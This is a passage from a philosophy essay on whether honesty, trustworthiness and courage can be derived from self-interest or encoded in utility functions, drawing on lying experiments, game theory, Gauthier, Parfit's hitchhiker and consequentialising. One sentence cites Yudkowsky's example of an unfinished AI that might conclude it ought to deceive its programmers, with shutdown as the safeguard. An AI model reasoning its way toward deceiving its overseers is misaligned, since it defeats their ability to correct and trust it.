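A decision theorist can reply that "the organ is repaired and I kept my promise" is a different outcome from "the organ is repaired". If keeping the promise adds $k$ to the nephew's utility, repairing the organ is worth $20+k$ and helping the hospice is still worth 50. He should repair the organ if $k$ is more than 30. The man with the old coat made no promise, so he gets no $k$ and should give to the hospice. One utility function therefore fits both men, although the general method of putting features of an act into its outcome has further problems.

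The reply also allows for promises that people ought to break. If $k$ is 40 and the hospice would use the money to save a life, to which the nephew assigns a utility of 500, he should break his word. Teichmann could accept this. In a note in *The Importance of the Past*, he considers a theorist who measures the value of Emily's flowers by the smallest sum you would take instead of sending them. He says this shows, at best, that a forward-looking reason could outweigh the backward-looking one, but it doesn't turn one into the other.

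In this reply, the theorist doesn't explain why a kept promise should add anything. If kept promises were simply good things to have, the nephew could gain 40 every morning by promising a stranger that he will eat breakfast and then eating it. The theorist can prevent this by subtracting 40 for a broken promise instead of adding 40 for a kept one. Repairing the organ is then worth 20 and helping the hospice 10, so the nephew still keeps his word and has no reason to make pointless promises. But expected utility theory gives her no reason to prefer the second version to the first. She prefers it because she already knows that a promise binds the person who made it, which is what the number was supposed to account for.

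### What people do when they can lie for money

If people value honesty in the sense that lying lowers their utility, they should lie more as the gain from lying grows. Enough money should get anyone to lie if their loss of utility from lying is finite.

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, tested this with a two-player game. Only the sender knows how much money each of two options would pay. The sender gives the receiver a message saying which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. Seventy-five pairs of students played each of three versions. In every version, the option that is better for the sender is worse for the receiver, so a selfish sender who expects the receiver to follow the message will lie. Receivers followed it about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as senders expected.

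To separate dislike of lying from concern for the other player, Gneezy had other students choose between the same two options directly, without sending a message. The computer carried out their choice with a probability of 80 per cent, to match the chance that a receiver would follow a message. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, report these results:

| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Lied to get it | Took it when no lie was necessary |
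|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Many people would take a dollar from a stranger but wouldn't lie to get it. People also lied less when the lie did more damage and more when it paid better. This could mean that they weighed the harm against the gain, but the share who would take the money when no lie was needed, shown in the last column, changed in the same direction. If about half the people who want the money never lie, and the rest lie whenever they want it, the rate of lying will rise and fall with that share. The actual proportions who lied, among those who wanted the money, were 55, 40 and 57 per cent. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued in *Would I Lie to You?* (2009) that Gneezy's data can't rule out this simpler explanation, on which some people wouldn't lie for any amount offered in the experiment.

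Battigalli and colleagues explain the lying column by guilt. In their model, a sender loses some utility for each dollar by which the receiver falls short of what he thinks she expects. Suppose he thinks she expects $10, and he loses 0.3 units of utility for each missing dollar. In the first version, she gets $6 if he tells the truth and $5 if he lies. Lying adds only 0.3 of guilt and earns him an extra dollar, so he lies. In the second version, she would get $15 if he told the truth, so lying leaves her $5 short of what she expects and creates 1.5 of guilt. He would still earn only one extra dollar by lying, so he tells the truth. In the third, lying creates the same 1.5 of guilt but earns him an extra $10, so he lies.

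The theory also explains why Phil Hellmuth, a poker champion who says he never lies outside poker, cheerfully lied to an opponent about the cards after a hand. Poker players expect such lies. The theory is harder to extend to the nephew, because his aunt won't receive any payoff that could disappoint her.

Later experiments raise doubts about how much people mind lying as such. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated a study by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy in which a sender tells a receiver the result of a die roll, and both earn more if the receiver guesses it wrongly. A significant fraction of senders told the truth anyway, as in the original study, which seems to show a pure dislike of lying. But the vast majority of them told Vanberg that they hadn't expected their partner to follow the message. So they may have told the truth while expecting it to lead to the wrong guess, just as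 a lie would if the receiver believed it. Vanberg also designed two new experiments to detect a pure aversion to lying, and they found no evidence of one.

A good cause can make people less honest. In *Replication: Erat and Gneezy's white lies paradigm* (2024), workers reported their own performance, and they misreported most when a charity benefited. They were also less likely to skip the task when it served a good cause, so it seems they cared about the cause and misreported to help it.

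### A private roll of a die

A sender in Gneezy's game knows that the experimenter can see the lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, removed that problem. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result of the first roll. They received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the group's reports should be evenly spread if everyone is honest, with 16.7 per cent for each payoff. The 389 people who took part in the main version for the first time reported:

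| Payoff in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing. If the 6.4 per cent who reported zero were honest, and honest people are equally likely to roll each number, about 6 × 6.4 = 39 per cent of the students were honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22 per cent would report a five whatever they had rolled. The excess of fours must come from people who lied but didn't take the maximum.

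The students would have earned 2.50 francs on average by reporting honestly and 5 francs by lying as much as possible. They earned about 3.52 francs, so they gave up nearly 60 per cent of what they could have gained by lying. Modesty explains little of this, because when 34 students could simply choose a payoff without rolling, 85 per cent took the full 5 francs.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries reported something only they could see. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of the possible gains from lying. The World Economic Forum's *People don’t lie as much as they could, study finds* (2016) describes a cross-country study of die rolls in which reports were more inflated where corruption was high, although people there mostly exaggerated a little instead of claiming the maximum.

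Raising the stakes makes little difference to how much people lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs for 80 students and found no clear change, and *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) found the same in a broader online sample in the United Kingdom. This is some evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed price, since higher payoffs should then have led to more lies. But the price may rise with the size of the lie, and experiments with payoffs of a few francs don't show what people would do for a year's salary.

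Repetition had a larger effect. When 111 of the Zurich students happened to take part again, the share reporting a four or a five rose from 52 to 77 per cent, and the estimated share of honest people fell to 27 per cent. If honesty is a settled disposition, some of those who looked honest the first time didn't have it. But 25 students reported a payoff of three or less the second time, and their earlier reports were almost evenly spread, as honest reports would be. From these the researchers estimated that at least 35 per cent of the repeat participants were honest both times. The two estimates don't quite agree, and both are based on small numbers of students.

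### Models with a cost of lying

A simple aversion to lying can explain why some people are honest and others claim five, but it has trouble explaining why more than one-sixth of people report a four. Suppose people exaggerate by one franc because a bigger lie would bother them too much. Those who rolled a three will report a four, but those who rolled a four will report a five, so the number of fours stays the same. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show more generally that if the aversion depends on the amount gained, fours can't make up more than one-sixth of the reports.

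Newer models therefore add a cost of being thought a liar. A simple version is

$$U(r)=m(r)-c\,L(r)-s\,q(r)$$

where $m(r)$ is the money for reporting $r$, $L(r)$ is 1 if the report is a lie and 0 if it is true, and $q(r)$ is the share of people reporting $r$ who others think are lying. The numbers $c$ and $s$ measure how much the person minds lying and how much she minds looking like a liar.

The Zurich students' own guesses give a rough idea of $q$. When 41 newcomers guessed how others had reported, the average guess was 28.2 per cent for a five and 16.8 per cent for a four. Only 16.7 per cent of people actually roll a five, so about 40 per cent of those who report one must be lying if the guesses are right. Hardly anyone who reports a four would be. Take a student who rolled a one, with $c=1$ and $s=4$:

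| Report | Money | Cost of lying | Cost of being thought a liar | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

She reports a four. If she cared half as much about looking like a liar, a five would be worth 3.2 and she would report that. If she disliked lying more, with $c=3.5$, both lies would be worth less than 1 and she would tell the truth. So one formula can produce all the types of people the experiment found. It also has the stranger implication that some people would lie and lose money to look honest. A student who really rolled a five, with $s=4$ but $c$ only 0.5, gets 3.4 from the truth and 3.5 from reporting a four.

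### What the models can tell us about motives

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to separate the many proposed models, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. But a model can fit the main pattern without any preference for being honest. A later theoretical paper, also called *Lies in Disguise*, assumes that people mind only how much others perceive them to cheat. That assumption is enough to produce honest people, partial liars and people who take the maximum.

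It is not obvious whose opinion would matter in a private die roll. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had 137 students take their winnings from an envelope and drop the rest into a box, so that no one could link a report to a person. These students behaved much like the other participants. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, van de Ven and Villeval (2015) added an observer to Gneezy's game and found that revealing the sender's identity to the observer made no difference to lying. Perhaps the opinion that matters is the person's own. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think people want to go on believing that they are honest, and a small lie may let them do so.

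Even a model that fitted perfectly would not show why someone tells the truth, because $c$ only measures how much money it takes to get her to lie. One student may report a one because she would feel bad about lying, and another because the die came up one. If both would lie for 4 francs but not for 3, they have the same $c$. The forgetting pill would affect them differently. The first student could take it and claim her 5 francs without feeling bad, but it would give the second no reason to change her report.

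## Attempts to derive the virtues from the pursuit of one's own ends

Philosophers since Hobbes have hoped to show that people who want only ordinary things, such as safety, money and company, have reason to become honest, trustworthy or brave. Most attempts begin with self-interest, because a derivation that began with a love of honesty would prove very little. For example, a student who is paid according to the die roll she reports gives up as much as four francs if she rolls a one in private and reports it truthfully. But if being an honest person also brings her better jobs, friends and business partners, she may gain more than she loses.

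### Neighbours who will need each other again

David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they worked together on both days. But the second farmer expects that the first will have no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in. So the second farmer stays at home, and both lose their crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as a version of the dilemma in which one player moves first.

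Suppose two farmers can each give the other a day's help, which lowers the helper's payoff by $c=2$ and raises the other's by $b=5$. If both help, each gains 3. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, he loses 2 and the other gains 5. Biologists call this the donation game, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes it as the most basic model of reciprocity. If the farmers play only once, each does better by staying home, whatever the other does.

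Now suppose that after each harvest there is a chance $p$ of another, and that each farmer helps until the other lets him down. A farmer who always helps can expect

$$(b-c)(1+p+p^2+\dots)=\frac{b-c}{1-p}$$

while one who never helps gets $b$ once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good if

$$\frac{b-c}{1-p}\ge b,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p\ge\frac{c}{b}$$

| Chance of another harvest | Always helping | Never helping |
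|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 5 |

In this derivation the farmers choose at the same time. Hume's first farmer has a stronger temptation, because his own corn is already in the barn when he chooses. If he returns the favour, he loses $c$ now and gains $b-c$ at each later harvest, so returning it is worthwhile if $-c+p(b-c)/(1-p)\ge 0$. This also simplifies to $p\ge c/b$.

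The condition applies only if the neighbour reciprocates. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a strategy a "partner" if it never defects first and can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Anyone who meets a partner does best by cooperating fully. But never helping is also an equilibrium, as García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, because a farmer who helps a neighbour who never helps back loses 2 each time. Their simulations also show how cooperation can collapse. While everyone is cooperating, unconditional helpers do as well as reciprocators, so their numbers can rise by chance until defectors can easily exploit them.

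Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit for tat, is to help first and then copy the other player's last move. If two farmers who play it occasionally slip up, one missed day starts a long run of alternating refusals. Over time they average 1.5 per harvest instead of 3, the same as if they had decided by tossing coins. Forgiving some refusals works better. By a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Per Molander, a farmer with these payoffs who expects to go on almost indefinitely can overlook up to 60 per cent of them without making it worthwhile for the other farmer to exploit him.

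If both farmers know which harvest will be the last, neither has a reason to help with it, so neither has a reason to help with the one before, and so on back to the first. But people in long games of known length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, perhaps because they aren't certain the other player reasons this way.

A farmer could do all of this without being trustworthy. If he helps only because $p$ is greater than $c/b$, he will stop when his neighbour puts the farm up for sale.

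### Honest faces

Trustworthy people might still do better in a single deal if others could see that they were trustworthy. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but people who know you do it have good reason to trust you when you aren't blushing.

In his model, people are either honest or dishonest, and each person gives off a signal of character. The signals form two overlapping bell curves, centred on 2 for dishonest people and 3 for honest ones, so some dishonest people look more honest than some honest people do. In a simpler version, people look either honest or dishonest. Suppose 80 per cent of honest people and 20 per cent of dishonest people look honest. Two strangers can make one deal with the farmers' payoffs, or walk away with nothing. A person who makes the deal helps if and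 only if they are honest.

An honest person should accept a deal only if the other person has at least a 2/5 chance of being honest, since a 2/5 chance of gaining 5 just offsets the 2 given up. If half the population is honest, a stranger who looks honest has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 chance of being honest, and one who looks dishonest has only a 0.2 chance. Honest people will therefore deal only with those who look honest, and deals happen only when both people look honest.

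| Share of honest people | Whom honest people deal with | Average for the honest | Average for the dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | those who look honest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 80% | anyone | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Honest people do better than dishonest people when between about 22 and 73 per cent of the population is honest. Above 73 per cent, even a stranger who looks dishonest is likely enough to be honest to be worth trusting, so honest people stop looking at faces, which benefits cheats. If the more successful type spreads, the population will settle at about 73 per cent honest. Frank's model also produces a stable mixture of the two types.

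When fewer than about 14 per cent of people are honest, even someone who looks honest is too likely to be dishonest, so honest people never deal with each other. The economist Joseph Harrington made an objection of this kind in 1989. Frank had cut off the ends of his bell curves, so a few honest people gave signals that no dishonest person could match, and they could recognise each other however rare they were. If some dishonest people can match every signal, honesty can't spread from a few people in a very large population.

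The philosopher Bruno Verbeek, who uses Frank's result to explain trustworthiness, answers that farming communities are small. In a village of fourteen people with the faces described above, three honest villagers would be enough for deals to begin, although the dishonest would still earn more at first. Three honest people would be far too few in a city of a million.

Verbeek also uses the model to distinguish trustworthiness from kindness. An altruist helps his neighbour whether or not he promised to, whereas a trustworthy person helps because he promised. Verbeek then argues that trustworthiness contributes to a flourishing life, since human life is essentially social and people who keep their promises can take part in more of it. This argument depends on a view of what a good life is, which the game theory doesn't supply.

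Mimicry seriously threatens the whole approach. A cheat born with an honest face would do better than anyone else, so one would expect such faces to spread until they no longer indicated honesty. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* concludes that evolution can't justify cooperation through physical signs of how people will behave, though a model in which people are partly transparent can justify it. The evidence on human faces is mixed. People who try to spot strangers' lies usually do only slightly better than chance. But in an experiment Frank published in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

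### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In these models, people are honest or dishonest without choosing to be. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would choose to be honest. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate on fair terms only with people they expect to do the same, but do so even when they could gain by cheating.

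Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are disposed to do but sometimes get it wrong. Complete transparency would cause logical problems. For example, if one player's strategy is to copy you, and yours is to do the opposite of whatever he does, you can't both succeed.

Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, $s$ the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and $e$ the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. With the farmers' payoffs, their expected utilities are

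$$EU(\text{constrained})=r\,s\,(b-c)-(1-r)\,e\,c$$

$$EU(\text{straightforward})=r\,e\,b$$

so it is better to be a constrained maximiser if

$$\frac{s}{e}>\frac{b}{b-c}+\frac{(1-r)\,c}{r\,(b-c)}$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when $s$, the rate at which they recognise each other, is more than 7/3 times $e$, the rate at which they are exploited. If they recognise each other 60 per cent of the time and straightforward maximisers exploit them 20 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers average 0.7 and straightforward ones 0.5. If the rate of exploitation rises to 30 per cent, the averages are 0.6 and 0.75, so straightforward maximisers do better. When only a tenth of people are constrained maximisers, $s$ must be nearly eight times $e$, so Gauthier's argument has the same problem as Frank's in a society where few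 people are honest.

Gauthier also has a problem that Frank doesn't. Someone deciding which type to be has to know $r$, but if everyone is deciding at once, $r$ depends on what they all choose. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument therefore works only for a single rational actor who joins a population that follows rules without choosing them.

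Critics have objected even more to what happens after the choice. *Morals by Convention*, a 2012 thesis on Gauthier, describes how he follows Hobbes in asking whether it is rational to be disposed to keep an agreement, rather than whether it is rational to keep it. It may be rational to acquire the disposition because other people can see it. But once the other farmer has done his day's work, a constrained maximiser would gain by becoming a straightforward one. Gauthier answers that a constrained maximiser "reasons in a different way", so if the disposition is rational, acting on it is too.

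### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests this answer. A man is stranded in the desert without any money and will die if he is left there. A driver stops and offers to take him to town if he will pay her when they arrive. She will never see him again and couldn't enforce the agreement, so she will take him only if she believes he will pay. Suppose his life is worth 1,000 to him, the fare costs him 10, and she judges people correctly nine times out of ten.

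| | Expected utility before the ride | Utility in town |
|---|---|---|
| A man who will pay | 0.9 × 990 = 891 | 990 |
| A man who won't | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 1,000 |

In the desert, the man is far better off if he is someone who will pay, and he would still be slightly better off even if the driver were right only 51 per cent of the time. Once in town, he can save 10 by leaving without paying.

Most decision theorists say he should walk away, because paying can't cause the driver to have stopped. They agree that he would have been wise to make himself someone who pays. Parfit thought the two judgements were compatible. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so the robber's threats no longer work. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make the crazy things he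 does under its influence rational.

If Parfit is right, Gauthier has shown at most that self-interest gives people a reason to become trustworthy, not a reason to keep their word when the time comes. The hitchhiker should be willing to give up as much as 890 for a device that avoids this difficulty by taking the fare from his bank account automatically, provided the driver knows about it.

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational person doesn't need the device. A resolute chooser adopts the best available plan and then carries it out, as long as nothing unexpected happens. He has the same preferences as someone who always reconsiders, but he satisfies them better and doesn't have to spend anything on the device. One can object that once he is in town, the plan has already got him there, and paying now goes against his preference for keeping the money.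 McClennen would say that a person who reasons like that will usually die in the desert, which is true, but the man in town already knows that he survived.

In 1994 Gauthier defended a more cautious view, that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan passes this test, since 990 is much better than his prospects without it. A man's plan to burn down his own house unless his neighbour moves out fails the test if the neighbour stays.

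In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the same verdict about the hitchhiker by changing how agents evaluate their options. Under their functional decision theory, a person asks which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure makes a difference. The driver's prediction is one such place, because she is in effect working out what his procedure would tell him to do in town. He therefore compares 891 with 100, even when he is already in town, and pays.

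The dispute is largely about whether he may use the fact that he has already arrived. A causal decision theorist thinks ignoring that fact would be absurd. A functional decision theorist thinks that an agent who uses it will predictably do worse, and that this counts against the agent's way of deciding.

However the dispute turns out, functional decision theory doesn't quite give the man a reason to keep his promises. If the driver trusted him because he had expensive shoes, her prediction didn't depend on how he decides, and he should keep the money. If she read him accurately, he should pay even if he never promised anything. Fidelity would instead make his obligation to pay depend on whether he promised. A resolute chooser comes closer to fidelity because he acts on a plan, but he could have made that plan without promising anything.

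### Secret betrayals

Paul Christiano's defence of integrity has the same structure but applies to a much wider range of choices. He says that he picks the action whose consequences he likes best, except that he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he takes into account that she would have known he would reveal it, and so would usually never have told him.

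By this reasoning, the nephew who promised his dying aunt that he would repair the organ should keep his promise. He values helping the hospice at 50 and repairing the organ at 20. But if she had known that he would give her money to the hospice, she would not have trusted him with it. Suppose she would instead have spent it on something he cares nothing about. His choice is then between an outcome worth 20 to him and one worth 0.

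Christiano knows that his decision doesn't change what people believed about him earlier. He argues that pretending it does leads to roughly the right decisions, because his character does affect what people expect of him. They know his reputation, remember how he and similar people have behaved, try to read his intentions and reason about what he is likely to do. Some of these ways of predicting him give him a reason to behave well only under the decision theory he accepts, which is related to Yudkowsky's.

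Christiano argues that a small chance of being caught in a betrayal matters more than it seems to, because people draw stronger conclusions from what someone does when he expects to get away with it. Suppose a friend has a 50 per cent chance of catching him, and would then trust him less, leaving him worse off by 20 units. If she has only a 5 per cent chance, he thinks her loss of trust might be about ten times as great, leaving him worse off by 200. His expected loss is 10 in both cases.

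This is a good point about ordinary deceptions, but the increase has a limit, because he has only so much trust to lose. If losing all of it would reduce his utility by 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of discovery reduces his expected utility by at most 0.001. The nephew's promise was secret, so in his case the argument depends almost entirely on whether his aunt could read his character, and on the disputed claim that he should still care about that now.

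Christiano's integrity also differs from the ordinary kind. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away something he wanted to hide. He treats a promise as one consideration among others, although often a large one.

Yudkowsky has another argument for keeping rules, which doesn't depend on anyone finding out. People make mistakes, especially when a conclusion suits them, so someone who works out that he should do something normally terrible has probably made an error. Suppose that breaking a certain rule really is for the best in 1 per cent of cases. A person recognises 90 per cent of these, but also wrongly thinks he has found an exception in 5 per cent of the other cases. When breaking the rule looks best to him, the chance that he is right is

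$$\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.15$$

If someone gains 10 by breaking the rule when he is right and loses 50 when he is wrong, he should expect to lose about 41 by trusting his own judgement. So the accountant has a reason not to forge an invoice even if she is sure that it would expose ten frauds, because many people who forge invoices are sure that they have a good reason.

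The obvious reply is that she should include her own unreliability in the calculation, and forge the invoice if forging it still comes out ahead. Yudkowsky answers that whatever corrupted the first calculation may corrupt the second. His first example is an unfinished AI. Its programmers would want it to shut down automatically, rather than reconsider, if it ever concluded that it ought to deceive them, because that conclusion would itself be a sign that something had gone wrong.

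Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules should bind people no matter what they know. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. The ferry's watchman had caught them on board and let them stay, believing they were hiding from the Gestapo. The saboteurs decided not to warn him. Yudkowsky writes that he can't say a word against what they did.

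His argument is the most useful one against secret betrayals, since an error does the same damage whether or not anyone sees it. But it gives the accountant a reason not to lie only when she might be wrong about the results. If she wanted only profit and could make a small, safe one by cheating a stranger, there would be little she could be wrong about, so the argument would give her little reason not to cheat.

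### Whether courage pays

Courage is a harder test, because a brave person may lose much more than money. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that a rational egoist would still choose to be brave. He argues in *Ethics* (1977), in a passage Dearden quotes in full in *Error and Ignorance in Ethics*, that brave people are more likely to achieve whatever they set out to do, since most worthwhile projects involve some risk. He adds that other people prefer them as partners, because courage and cowardice are both hard to hide. Mackie admits that sometimes only a coward would survive, but he replies that nobody can be a coward on just those occasions. A person who was ready to run away then would also have run away many times when he shouldn't have.

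Dearden objects that staying out of danger is also in a person's interest, so saying that courage benefits its possessor amounts to saying that reasons of self-interest can conflict. He also thinks Mackie assumes that brave people will be lucky enough to take many risks before one kills them. The appeal to habit doesn't help either, because each risk a person takes may make him readier to take the next, until one ends in disaster.

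An expected utility calculation can answer part of this. Suppose each year of life is worth 10 to a timid man and 12 to a brave one, who gets more of what he wants but runs some extra risk of death at the end of each year. If both would otherwise live another forty years, the timid man can expect a total of 400. The brave man can expect about 436 if his extra risk is 0.5 per cent a year, but only 397 if it is 1 per cent. Mackie therefore doesn't have to assume a kindly fate, but whether courage benefits a man depends on how dangerous it is, so it might benefit a merchant but not an infantryman.

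It also depends on what the man wants. If he mostly wants to be left in peace, courage might raise the value of each year only from 10 to 10.05, and he should stay timid even at the lower risk. Dearden mainly complains that nobody knows how to show that such a man cares too much about his safety, and expected utility theory doesn't show it either. Mackie's argument therefore works only for people with ambitious projects, and it gives them a reason to be brave only about those projects. The man who sees a child drowning while he is walking alone by a river has no project that requires him to jump in, unless he already cares about the child.

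Mackie's argument is weakest when the brave act is certain to be fatal. Suppose ten soldiers are retreating across a bridge. If they can trust each other, they will draw lots, and the loser will hold the bridge and die while the other nine escape. If they can't, nobody will hold it, and half of them will die. Before the draw, each soldier therefore has a strong self-interested reason to be courageous. If he and his comrades are all visibly steady, his chance of survival is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

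Then one of them draws the short straw. He will have no further dealings with anyone, so $p$ is zero and repeated exchange gives him no reason to stay. On the standard view he should run, just as the hitchhiker should keep his money. He may also run under Gauthier's later test, since certain death is worse than the even chance he would have had if the soldiers had never made the plan. A resolute chooser would stay, and so would someone who evaluates whole policies from before the draw, as some versions of functional decision theory require. But on these views he should give up his life because of odds that no longer apply to him.

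The farm boy who refused to join the SS didn't even have odds of this kind, since nobody had offered him a better chance of survival for standing firm. A self-interested derivation would have to show that his disposition was generally useful and that he was unlucky to be in a situation where it killed him. That might explain how people like him come to exist, but it makes his refusal sound like an accident.

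### Whether these are the right reasons

Even if the derivations worked perfectly, the accountant's reason not to defraud patients would be that fraud tends to damage the person who commits it. Mistreating the patients who never got their wheelchairs would matter only because it might harm the accountant. H. A. Prichard objected to this kind of argument in 1912. He thought that proving to someone that keeping his promises will make him happier may make him want to keep them, but doesn't show him that he ought to.

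Frank's model offers the best reply. An honest face is valuable only if it is hard to fake, and the most reliable way to look as if you would hate to cheat people is to actually hate it. A person would then serve her own interests better by not thinking about them at all, just as Railton's tennis player wins more often once he loves the game. This would also fit the experiments in which many people report a private die roll honestly, even though they could safely profit by lying. A selfish person could accept the argument, spend years acquiring a conscience, and then report a fraud because it harms the patients.

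This reply makes it much less embarrassing to say that virtue serves one's own ends. But her reason for acquiring a conscience now differs from the reasons her conscience gives her. If she later learned that honesty no longer served her ends, her original argument would imply that she should get rid of her conscience, even though her conscience would require her to keep it. The derivation can't show that she should follow her conscience.

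All these mechanisms reward people for being good partners to those who can reward them in return, so she may have no reason to be honest with anyone else. Gauthier accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. In *Morals by Convention*, he describes a rich man who need not let a starving woman take the crumbs from his table, although he would hardly miss them.

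Worse, criminals need trustworthy partners too. The executives who billed the health fund for missing wheelchairs had to rely on each other's silence. They expected to keep working together, and in a small industry they would soon find out who was discreet. By the standards of repeated exchange and visible character, the accountant was a bad partner, because she broke the trust of people who could help her for the rest of her career to protect patients she would never meet.

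Gauthier tries to exclude cases like this with a rule adapted from John Locke, that nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's. He argues that rational people would accept the rule, using a story about masters who agree to free their slaves on terms that still favour the masters. Once free, the slaves have no reason to keep an agreement they accepted only because they were in chains, so the masters would do better to begin from a fair position. This is a reason to be fair to people whose cooperation you will need later, but the executives could get everything they wanted without the patients' cooperation.

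## Attempts to build the virtues into the utility function

Arguments from self-interest can end up favouring the executives who kept the fraud secret over the accountant who exposed it. A decision theorist can avoid this by taking the accountant's honesty as given, rather than deriving it from something else she wants, and looking for a utility function that ranks her options as an honest person would. Finding one would show that one can describe virtuous people as maximising something, but it wouldn't show why anyone should be virtuous.

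### Turning a rule into a ranking of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a general method for this, called consequentialising. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Many people reject this because they think it can be wrong to break a promise even when breaking it has the best outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for turning such people into consequentialists, which is to take the features of an act that they think matter and "build them into the consequences". Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) gives much the same recipe and argues that it works for any plausible moral theory.

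Suppose the accountant follows the rule that one must not forge documents. As with the nephew's promise, the theorist counts the forgery itself as part of the outcome and subtracts, say, 10 from its utility for each forgery, whoever commits it.

Subtracting 10 for every forgery isn't always enough to rule out forging. If two colleagues will each forge an invoice unless the accountant forges one, forging subtracts 10 and refusing subtracts 20, so she should forge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* has a similar example about Abe, who can stop two other people from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't. In 1983 Amartya Sen proposed that the ranking of outcomes could depend on whose ranking it is. If the accountant's ranking subtracts 30 for her own forgery and 10 for anyone else's, she should refuse. Each colleague's ranking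 likewise subtracts more for that colleague's own forgery. The usual justification is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so Abe has a reason to prefer that he keep his promise, and a bystander doesn't have that reason.

Courage requires a further adjustment. A single ranking that puts going into the river to save the child above staying on the bank makes it wrong to stay. Most people think that going in is heroic but that the man is allowed to stay. Some consequentialists therefore use two rankings. One is based only on other people's interests, and the other gives the agent's own interests ten times the weight of anybody else's. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

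If each life is worth 100, going in is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to others and staying is worth nothing to them. On the other ranking, going in is worth 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 850 and staying is worth 1,000. Each option comes first on one ranking, so he may do either. The factor of ten is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry admits. The larger difficulty for a decision theorist is that the two rankings don't make up a single utility function or determine what he will do.

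Consequentialising a moral theory can reproduce its verdicts but reverse its reasons for them. W. D. Ross thought that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. Christopher Howard objects that consequentialising turns concern for a victim into a self-indulgent preference for not doing wrong oneself. The encyclopedia's answer is that this preference may itself rest on respect for the victim. That seems right, but then respect for the victim explains the choice, which the ranking only describes.

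Other theories can absorb their rivals just as easily. Kantians think that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If they add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness, they will agree with utilitarians about every case. So the fact that we can restate a view as consequentialism is no evidence that it was already consequentialist. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, it matters more whether we should consequentialise a theory than whether we can. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives one practical reason to do so, which is that a theory that ranks outcomes can use the mathematics of expected utility when the facts are uncertain.

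### The last apple

To account for good manners, the theorist has to describe outcomes in fine detail. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss Sen's 1993 example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if the basket had held two.

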